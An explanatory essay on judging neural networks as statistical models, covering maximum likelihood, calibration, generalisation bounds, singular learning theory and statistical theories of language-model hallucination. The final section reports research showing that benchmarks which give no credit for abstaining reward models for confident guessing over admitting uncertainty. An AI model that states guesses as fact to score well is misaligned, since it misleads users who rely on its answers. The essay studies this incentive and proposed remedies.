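# Are neural networks best understood as statistical models when judging their errors and limits?

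## What does it mean to call a neural network a statistical model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. A network might take in a photograph and return the name of the object in it, or take in the start of a sentence and return a likely next word. Large language models, or "language models" for short, are networks that predict and produce text after training on very large amounts of it. Today's chatbots run on them.

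Fitting functions to data is a standard part of statistics, so many researchers and regulators judge a neural network as they would any fitted model. They count its errors on a sample of cases, put a confidence interval around the count, and read its outputs as probabilities. Others think this approach misses the errors that matter most, such as those on cases unlike the training data, and ignores how the network works and what goals a system seems to pursue. They disagree partly because "neural networks are statistical models" can mean several things, and people often defend one meaning with evidence for another.

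### A small classifier

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions with adjustable parameters. Fitting the model means choosing one member of the family to suit the data. For example, a model of a coin toss has a single parameter p, the probability of heads. After three heads in four tosses, the usual choice is p = 3/4, because that value makes those tosses most probable. Statisticians call this rule maximum likelihood.

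A network follows the same pattern with far more parameters. In *Transgressing the boundaries*, Hartmann and Richter (2023) define the standard feed-forward network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the output to the next layer. Without the nonlinear step, the stack would reduce to one linear formula.

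Suppose a small network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For one photograph its last layer produces three scores: 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p(k) = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

The resulting probabilities are 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. The training loss, known as cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.41 if the animal is a cat and about 2.41 if it is a fox. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss over the examples.

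Training a network this way is maximum likelihood estimation. If the examples are independent, the probability of the whole set of labels is the product of the probabilities that the network gave to each correct one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximisation into minimisation. So the weights with the lowest average loss are the ones that make the observed labels most probable. *Probabilistic deep learning*, a chapter of University of Cambridge course notes, derives this result and a similar one for networks that predict quantities, where minimising squared error amounts to assuming bell-shaped noise around the prediction. According to the notes, this interpretation takes some effort to accept. Most people would object to calling the label of a cat photograph a random variable that equals "cat" with probability 92%, since the animal is plainly a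 cat.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved that the loss reaches its minimum when each output equals the true probability of its class given the input. In their simulations on artificial problems with known probabilities, three kinds of network came close to the true values, but the estimates got worse with less training data or a smaller network. The proof describes only the minimum of the loss. A real network may stop short of that minimum, be too small to reach it, or train on data that contain the classes in the wrong proportions. Its outputs then have the form of probabilities but don't match the true ones. Why a network fitted to one set of examples does well on new ones is a separate theoretical problem.

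### From next-word prediction to post-training

A language model is the same classifier with a much longer list of classes. The classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the input is all the text so far. In *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025) write the loss for a text as the negative sum of the log probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so training adjusts the network to make the collected text as probable as possible. Nobody has to label the text, because the token that comes next serves as the label. The network produced by this first stage of training is called a base model.

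Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers, which is still maximum likelihood estimation, but on a smaller, more selective set of text. Next, in the common method that Ji and colleagues describe, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. This is also a statistical fit, because the predicted probability of a preference is a softmax over the two answers' reward scores.

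The next step, reinforcement learning, no longer maximises the probability of a fixed set of data. Instead, the language model generates its own answers, and training changes the weights to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from the fine-tuned one. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under the fine-tuned model by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the total is one. For example, if the fine-tuned model gives one answer a probability of 70% and its rival 30%, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to about 95%. This increase reflects what the raters liked rather than new evidence about the world, so it tracks the truth only to the extent that the raters' preferences do.

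How far training departs from statistical estimation depends on the method. Ji and colleagues also cover direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the recorded comparisons. This is much closer to ordinary statistics, while training that rewards only the outcome of an attempt is furthest from it. The finished assistant defines a probability distribution over texts in every case, but the method affects whether that distribution is an estimate of anything.

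### What a stated probability leaves open

A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. A perfectly calibrated forecast can still be useless. If it rains in a town on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

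Statisticians also divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, so more data would not remove it. If half of all writers mean a certain pen stroke as a 1 and half mean it as a 7, the probability of each digit stays at 50% even after a million more samples. Richard and Lippmann warned against a rule of thumb of their day, which held that a network needs more training if its outputs are well away from zero and one. Such outputs may be correct when the classes overlap.

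Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data could supply. In the University of Cambridge notes' example, three heads in four coin tosses and three million heads in four million both give an estimate of 3/4, but the second estimate is far more reliable. The standard error, a usual measure of how far an estimate may be from the truth, is about 22 percentage points in the first case and 0.02 in the second. A classifier's output of 0.75 has the same defect as the 3/4 alone, because it doesn't show whether the classifier was trained on thousands of similar photographs or none.

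All of this assumes that the cases a system is used on resemble those it was built on. The training data are treated as a random sample from a source of cases called the training distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it is later used on, as when a network trained on daytime photographs is used at night. Hartmann and Richter point out that the expected loss, which training aims to reduce, is meaningful for later use only if the distribution of data stays the same after training.

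A shift in the data can make a network's outputs wrong even when every individual case looks familiar. Suppose a diagnostic network was trained on scans of which half showed disease, and is now used to screen a population in which one person in a hundred is ill. If sick and healthy scans look the same as before, an output of 90% should now be about 8%. Users can make this correction themselves if they know the new proportions, as Richard and Lippmann noted, but they often do not know them.

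Applying a test result to later use assumes that the test cases and later cases are exchangeable, meaning they could be shuffled together without changing their joint probability. If a clerk shuffles a box of 1,000 letters and tests a sorting system on the first 500, those letters are exchangeable with the other 500, but they may not be exchangeable with next year's letters.

### How statisticians met neural networks

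By the mid-1990s, the idea that neural networks are a kind of statistics was familiar. Cheng and Titterington (1994), in *Neural Networks*, reviewed the field for statisticians and linked perceptrons, the layered networks of the time, to regression and to discriminant analysis, an older method of sorting cases into classes. Sarle (1994), in *Neural Networks and Statistical Models*, went further and called the most common networks "nothing more than nonlinear regression and discriminant models". Bienenstock and Geman, in *Comment*, their published reply to Cheng and Titterington's review, agreed and suspected that much of the networks' appeal came from how they were presented.

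Bienenstock and Geman inferred from this that good performance on new samples depends almost entirely on how representative the training set is, or on whether the structure of the problem happens to suit the model. That has held up well. But they misjudged what networks could learn, even though they had correctly described them as statistical models. They argued that a network could hardly learn, from any training set of realistic size, to recognise objects regardless of pose, shape and lighting. That may have been true with the data of 1994, but networks trained on much larger collections of images later learned to do it.

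The statistician Leo Breiman, commenting in the same issue, noted that statisticians who present an analysis are asked "what's your data model?", while people who work with neural networks are asked "what's your accuracy?" Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, developed this contrast into an account of two cultures. In the data-modelling culture, to which Breiman assigned 98% of statisticians, an analyst assumes that a process of a certain form produced the data, estimates its parameters, and draws conclusions about the process. In the algorithmic culture, where Breiman placed neural networks, an analyst treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on cases not used for fitting.

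That division does not count a network as a model of nature, but its apparent conflict with Sarle is mostly about wording. A classifier defines a family of distributions and training picks one, but we can use it without believing that nature assigns labels by softmax. In his blog post *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019), Andrew Gelman calls networks "a special case of statistical models" but adds that they differ in practice, because the range of weight settings that are plausible given the data is too complicated to explore in full. People therefore use approximate methods and judge them by predictive accuracy, which is Breiman's criterion.

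Predictive accuracy also depends on an assumption. In Breiman's account, the theory behind algorithmic modelling assumes only that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution, which is stricter than exchangeability and implies it. Two of Breiman's consulting projects show how the role of this assumption can vary. Breiman's project to detect chlorine in chemical compounds randomly split 30,000 known compounds into 25,000 for fitting and 5,000 for testing, and reached 95% accuracy. The random split made the test compounds exchangeable with the rest of the collection. The project to forecast ozone in Los Angeles fitted its equations to five years of records and tested them on the following two. Nothing guaranteed that the later years would resemble the earlier ones, but the test matched how the city would use the forecasts. The equations raised too many false alarms, and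 the project failed.

### Three claims

Calling a neural network a statistical model can involve three claims. The first, about construction, is that a trained network is a statistical model fitted to data. The second, about measurement, is that error rates measured on samples are enough to predict how often and where a network will fail. The third, about confidence, is that the probabilities a network assigns to its answers are usable estimates of its uncertainty.

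The claim about construction can be true while the claim about measurement is false. Suppose a network fitted by maximum likelihood checks photographs for skin cancer and makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images, an error rate of 2%. But 300 of the images show dark skin, and 150 of the errors are among them. A clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin would see an error rate near 50%, even though the fitting hasn't changed. Counting errors by skin tone would have exposed this failure, if someone had thought to record it. Hartmann and Richter object more generally that guarantees about new data usually hold on average and are of little use for unexpected events. Zheng (2026), in *Probing the Stochastic Machine*, adds that even with a full description of a language model's architecture, training data and loss, we still have to discover much of its behaviour by experiment, including its tendency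 to change an answer when someone rephrases the question.

The claim about measurement also doesn't imply the claim about confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of cases, in every group and every year, but assigns a probability of 99% to every answer. Its measured error rate of 10% is an excellent guide to its future error rate. The 99% is useless, because an office that sends every answer below 95% to a human checker would send none. A language model's probability may also be about the wrong thing. In an example Zheng takes from legal scholarship, a language model asked for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term estimates which words would follow in its training text, which is not what a court wants to know.

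The claim about measurement does not depend on the claim about construction either. An inspector can count a customs officer's mistakes on 1,000 sampled parcels without assuming that the officer is a fitted distribution. So how far a network's training departs from maximum likelihood, including in post-training, does not by itself determine whether its measured error rate is valid.

Other ways of judging a system consider what error rates leave out. Breiman once trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, with different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Networks that agree on a test set can therefore disagree elsewhere, so some researchers study which features of the input a network responds to and the steps by which it arrives at an output. Chatbot users more often explain a wrong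 answer in terms of apparent beliefs and goals, saying that the system believed a false report or wanted to please. These explanations can be used to predict behavior in situations that nobody has sampled, but the predictions are only as reliable as the beliefs and goals are stable. Safety engineers look at the whole installation around a component. Besides its failure rate, they want to know what else fails along with it, what would catch the fault, and how much harm it could do before then. They may accept a network that errs on 2% of cases only if there is an independent check on its output.

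## Does statistical theory explain why neural networks generalise?

A network generalises if it does about as well on new cases as on the ones it was trained on. The difference between the two error rates is called the generalisation gap. Traditional statistics gives a reason to expect a large gap when a network has more weights than training examples. Such a network can match every example, including its accidental details, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has found a pattern. Yet many such networks do well on new data. If statistical theory could not explain this, calling networks statistical models would be correct but would do little to help us understand their errors.

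### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, leaving no relationship between image and label to learn. A network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images, but it scored 9.78% on test images, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training but got 85.75% of the test images right. The researchers had changed only the labels, so no property of the network or the training method alone can explain why the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

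When they randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted the whole training set, learning the pattern that remained and memorising the random labels. Its test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew.

These results undermined the usual measures of a model's capacity. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the family can match random labels on a given dataset. Both give upper limits on the generalisation gap, which become weaker as the family becomes more flexible. Since these networks match random labels perfectly, their Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1, and the resulting limit is trivial.

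Zhang and colleagues could not explain generalisation by regularisation either. Regularisation techniques discourage overfitting, for example by penalising large weights. Switching off two of them lowered the network's test accuracy on true labels only from 89% to 86%. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), the large research effort that followed had still not produced a satisfactory explanation.

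### The same behaviour in simple models

Wilson (2025) disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson first argues that much simpler models behave the same way.

One such behaviour is benign overfitting, in which a model can fit pure noise perfectly and still do well on data that contain a pattern. Wilson reproduces it with a polynomial of order 150, fitted with a penalty that is heavier on higher powers. If the data lie on a simple curve, the fit relies on the low powers, which are penalised less. If the data are noise, it also uses the high powers and passes through every point. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, also reproduces the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10.

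Another is double descent, in which a model's test error falls as it gets more parameters, rises as it begins to fit noise, then falls again once it has more than enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. Linear regression shows why. With as many parameters as data points, there is usually only one exact fit, and it has to fit all the noise. With more parameters, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be simpler. Wilson traces the discovery of double descent back to at least 1989.

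These models share a preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well, without ruling any out. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity don't capture it because they depend on everything a model family could fit, rather than on the solutions training is likely to produce.

The examples show that a model can memorise noise and still generalise, and that this is not unique to networks. They are weaker evidence that networks generalise for the same reason as the other models. Wilson fitted the polynomial with a penalty that favours simple curves, whereas a network trained without a penalty must get its preference for simplicity from somewhere else. Wilson suggests that weight settings that generalise well vastly outnumber those that overfit. In support, Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found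 a set with low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as conventionally trained ones. But Wilson accepts that research into how a network's size affects this preference is at an early stage.

### A bound from description length

Wilson's second argument is that an old theorem, the countable hypothesis bound, already covers these cases. A hypothesis h is a fully specified model, such as a network with all its weights fixed. If the n training cases are independent samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

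R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ × √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here R(h) is the expected loss on a new case from the training distribution, and R̂(h) is the average loss on the training data. Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 if we count errors. δ is the risk we accept that the guarantee fails. P(h) is a weight we assign to each hypothesis before seeing the data, and the weights add up to no more than one. P(h) doesn't have to express a belief about which hypothesis is true. The bound still holds if we choose P badly, but it will be loose.

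The proof starts with a single model fixed in advance. The chance that its average loss on n samples falls below its expected loss by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²). But training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate. We therefore give each candidate h a share P(h) of the total allowed failure probability δ. Setting exp(−2nε²/Δ²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the second term of the bound.

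To apply this to a network, researchers let P(h) halve with each extra bit in its compressed file. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the number of bits, plus a small correction. This choice is possible because few predictors have short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. With so few candidates, it is unlikely that any of them fits a large data set by luck.

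Suppose a network compresses to one megabyte, or 8 million bits, and we want 95% confidence. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 5.5 million and ln(1/δ) is only 3. With a billion independent samples, the second term is √(5.5 million / 2 billion), or about 0.05, so the error rate on new cases is at most about 5 percentage points above the training error. With a million samples, the term is about 1.7, or 170 percentage points, which makes the bound useless, or "vacuous" as researchers call it. The number of weights affects the bound only through the size of the compressed file.

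The same calculation distinguishes the two networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them will almost certainly need at least that many. The second term is then at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that has learned a real pattern can need far fewer bits. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights, although researchers had to alter the training considerably to get bounds like this.

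Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tested the link between compression and generalisation using only the training data. They trained a network on successively larger portions of the data and recorded its loss on each new portion before training on it. They then added up these losses and subtracted the finished network's loss on the same data. The difference reflects how much information the network had to take from the labels. It had correlations above 0.9 with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. This is what we would expect if compression explains generalisation, but a correlation can't prove that it does, and Yang and colleagues describe the question as still debated.

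### Bounds for language models

Text is harder because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the loss has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent samples and capped the loss by mixing a little random guessing into the predictions. They showed that the top guess for the next token from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights is wrong at most 96.4% of the time on new documents, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, and they got no worse overall for versions with up to 849 million weights. However, the researchers had to compress the models so severely that they often wrote ungrammatical text. An ordinary GPT-2 predicted text far better, but its bound was vacuous.

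Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count individual tokens as samples, even though tokens depend on each other. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use much larger files and needed only to round the weights of existing models. For Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which write fluently, the bound on next-token error was 47.5% with 7 billion weights and 58.3% with 70 billion. The larger model fits text better, but its bound is worse because its file is larger and the amount of data was the same.

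These token-level bounds are also limited to the passages in the data set and do not extend to new ones. Each next token is drawn afresh, as if the author had reached the same point and chosen the next word again.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the same quantity, but lets the data grow with the model, at about 20 tokens per weight. It uses the Pythia models, except the largest, with 12 billion weights, which did not compress properly. The bounds improved with model size. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 and the gap is at most about 1.8, while random guessing would give a loss of 11. A loss of 2 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%, on a geometric average. The bound guarantees that this average would not fall below about 2% on the redrawn tokens. That is far better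 than the one in 50,000 expected from random guessing, but much weaker than what the models achieve in practice.

Similar bounds now exist for post-training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Since the base model is fixed beforehand, only the change in its weights has to be described. By compressing that change to an extreme degree, they could guarantee an accuracy within 6 to 11% of the models' actual scores, provided that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The bound holds regardless of how training found the weights, so it applies even though reinforcement learning is not maximum likelihood estimation.

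Zhu and colleagues also point out that the description length drops out of the formula if the test data played no part in choosing the model. With 10,000 fresh cases and 95% confidence, the margin is then only 1.2 percentage points, however large the model. Testing on fresh cases is therefore the better way to measure an error rate. Compression bounds are useful because they connect a low error rate to a property of the model.

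### Why networks are singular models

The claim about construction needs a qualification, because most textbook formulas assume a regular statistical model, and neural networks are not regular. In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the parameters, and if it is positive definite, a small change in any direction affects the predictions.

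Networks fail both conditions. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. If the units replace negative numbers with zero, we can also double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out without changing the output. This works for any positive factor, including one very close to 1, so the weights can move in some directions without changing any prediction. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Fisher matrix of such a network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight setting, which makes the network what statisticians call a singular model.

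The usual standard errors for fitted parameters come from inverting the Fisher matrix, which is impossible when the matrix is degenerate. Standard errors for a measured error rate are unaffected, since they depend only on the sampled cases.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a popular score for choosing between models, also fails. It adds a penalty of (d/2) ln n to a model's total loss, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples, and the model with the lowest score is chosen. For Zhang and colleagues' network, with 1.6 million weights and 50,000 images, the penalty is about 8.9 million. Giving every class a probability of 10% for every image has a total loss of only about 115,000 and no penalty. The BIC would therefore rank this uniform guess above a network that gets 86% of test images right. Murfet and colleagues call this use of the BIC "a serious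 mathematical error", because the BIC's derivation assumes a regular model.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with such models. It replaces d/2 with a number λ, the learning coefficient, which depends on how much of the space of weights gives nearly the lowest possible loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *The Local Learning Coefficient* with two losses, each with two parameters. For w₁² + w₂², halving the tolerated loss halves the area of acceptable settings, and λ is 1, the same as d/2. For w₁²w₂⁴, halving the tolerated loss shrinks the area by only about 16%, so the parameters need much less precision, and λ is 1/4.

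Roughly, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated loss halves, which connects this theory to compression. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a formal version of the connection and reports that networks with a larger estimated λ tend to be harder to compress.

For large n, the expected generalisation error, measured as the distance between the predicted and true distributions, is about λ/n. This holds for Bayesian prediction, which averages over all weight settings in proportion to how plausible they are given the data. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. The error is generally larger for a single setting chosen by maximum likelihood.

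Lau and colleagues estimate λ for a trained network by perturbing its weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Their estimates matched the known values for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, training settings that raised test accuracy also lowered the estimate. The true values for that network are unknown, so the estimates are useful mainly for comparing similar networks.

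### What the theory leaves open

Wilson grants that networks are distinctive in other ways, though none is entirely unique to them. The most important is representation learning. Most statistical models combine features that someone chose in advance, while a network learns its own features and so learns which inputs to treat as similar. For example, it can learn to treat photographs of two different faces as similar because both are turned at the same angle, even if their pixels have little in common. Wilson says it is not entirely clear why networks learn representations so efficiently.

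Networks are also unusually versatile. For example, a language model trained only on text can make competitive forecasts of numerical series. Separately trained networks are also often connected by a path of weight settings along which the training loss stays close to zero. The networks along this path make different predictions on test cases, so more networks may fit the same data than Breiman's 32 solutions with equal test error suggest.

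The bounds also don't explain why training produces networks that fit their data and compress well. They show only that such networks will generalise. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work, where the course of training shows that a model's complexity is low but not why.

These results all concern an average over the training distribution, which is the more serious limitation for someone judging a network's errors. There is no guarantee if the distribution shifts, and even without a shift the results do not identify which cases will fail. Suppose the one-megabyte network from earlier reads handwritten addresses and made no errors on its billion training samples. Its error rate on new letters is then at most about 5%, but all the errors could be on letters in one script that makes up 4% of the post. We could apply the bound to that script alone, but with only 40 million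 samples it would rise to about 26%.

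## Does statistical theory explain why language models state falsehoods?

Statistical theory helps predict when language models will make one kind of error, hallucination, in which they present a plausible false statement as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

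Kalai and colleagues argue that fitting a model to text produces false statements even if every sentence in the text is true, and that the way developers test models then gives developers little reason to remove these errors. This is probably the strongest case for treating language models as statistical models, because it uses how they are made to calculate how often they will be wrong.

### From recognising errors to generating them

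Kalai and colleagues begin with the task of recognising true statements, which is easier than writing them. In their "Is-It-Valid" problem, a classifier has to label each statement as valid or as an error. Half of the test cases are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from all plausible errors.

Any base model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The error rates of the two tasks are then related by:

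generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with |E|, and δ measures miscalibration.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose the classifier accepts 10% of the errors. Each of these has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model must generate errors at least 10% of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up 20% of real text. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its output also falls below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because there are few valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Together, the two mistakes force a generation error rate of about 30%. The classification error rate is only half that, 15%, because valid statements and errors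 each make up half of the test, which accounts for the factor of 2.

The calibration term δ is the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. If 80% of real statements and 83% of generated ones are above the threshold, δ is 0.03. δ depends on what a model generates, not the confidence it states. Keeping δ small is a weak requirement, because a model that gave every statement the same probability would meet it.

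Training on text tends to make δ small. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down lowers the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss under this scaling, so δ is zero when rescaling can't lower the loss.

The same term allows for a model that could avoid errors altogether. Suppose a model only recites its training data, all of it true, and the data lack 20% of what real text contains. All of the model's output is above the threshold but only 80% of real text is, so δ is 0.2 and cancels the errors that the inequality would otherwise require. A model that always answers "I don't know" also has a large δ. Both models fit the distribution of text poorly, so training to predict text steers away from them.

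### Facts that appear only once

The inequality is useful only if we can tell how hard the classification is, which we can for some facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of the result for what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can settle. A person's birthday is arbitrary because knowing other people's birthdays does not help predict it. Whether 572 is less than 120,523 is a systematic fact, which a model can work out from a rule even if it has never seen those numbers together.

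If someone's birthday is missing from the training data, a model has no way to tell the true date from the 364 false ones. The error rate therefore depends on how much of the training distribution consists of facts missing from the data. This share is the chance that the next case will be new. We can't observe it directly, but Alan Turing found that it is about equal to the share of cases so far that occurred exactly once. This works because, if we remove one case at random from the data, the same fact will be missing from the rest only if it occurred once.

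Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. Suppose the training data contain a billion statements of birthdays, and 200 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else, perhaps because it was given only in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%, so about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people missing from the data. A calibrated base model devotes about the same share of its output to such people, and almost every date it gives them is wrong. It will therefore be wrong on at least about 20% of birthdays. The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

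error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the number of training examples, N, is a billion, the two middle terms total about one percentage point, so the error rate is at least 19% minus δ. With a million examples, they total about 12 points, and the lower bound drops to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method with an error rate of at most about 20%, so the bound can't be improved much.

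The singleton rate counts statements rather than people, and the bound assumes that users ask about people as often as the training data mention them. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, the error rate will be higher.

More data will not necessarily help. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of collection, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their training data, which can leave a repeated fact appearing only once.

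The theory also helps identify errors that may have other causes. Chatbots became notorious for inventing references to articles and legal cases. But a real article is usually mentioned in several places, so according to Kalai and Vempala, there is no statistical reason that a model must invent titles. They suggest the cause may instead be a model's limited capacity to store such details.

### Experiments with controlled data

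To test the theory, researchers need to know how often each fact appears in the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely disclose. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, made their own data sets of facts about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They repeated some facts more than others so that the share appearing only once, called the singleton rate, ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained simple models that predict each item only from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows.

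Miao and Kearns found the same pattern when they fine-tuned four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some of the biographies at the end of training. Repeating 5% of them ten times cut one model's hallucination rate by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model overconfident about those biographies, so its output drew less often on facts it had barely learned.

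However, late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models tested. Repetition at the start of training reduced it in those models, but only by 8–10%. Miscalibration therefore allows a lower hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee one. The experiments support the direction of the theory, but they used small models and very regular facts, so they don't show how much of a commercial chatbot's hallucination comes from singletons.

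### Why tests favour guessing

The bound applies most directly to base models. Post-training often reduces calibration, so the bound doesn't require a finished assistant to hallucinate at the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucinations largely to how developers grade their models.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, the second model wins by 70 points to 60, despite having made 30 false statements. Under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a wild guess might be right.

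Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstention. These nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, where a model's software fix either passes the tests or fails. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but an honest "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the journal version in *Nature* under a title that summarizes this argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

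Their remedy is to change the scoring of existing benchmarks and include the new rule in the instructions for each question. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a stated confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability c then scores on average:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The preprint's figure is 2, which corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.) Answering at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence the average is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. The guesser in the earlier example would now score 70 − 90 = −20, compared with 60 for the model that abstained.

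Whether a penalty discourages guessing depends on its size. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) uses Med-HALT, a medical benchmark that deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. If a blank scores zero, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Even a blind guess among four options, with a 25% chance, is worth making.

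Simple arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why assistants still hallucinate, but that is a claim about how companies develop their products, and they do not test it. Some later evidence is consistent with it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which models are rewarded for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Models therefore respond to this incentive when it is part of their training.

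Putting the rule in the instructions may be less effective than training on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), on stated scoring rules in open language models, distinguishes in its title between abstaining and following the rule. A model that abstains on the same fifth of questions whether the threshold is 50% or 90% is not following the rule. Kalai and colleagues propose checking whether a model follows it by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds. Other researchers are looking for the mechanism inside a network that determines whether it answers or abstains, as in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026).

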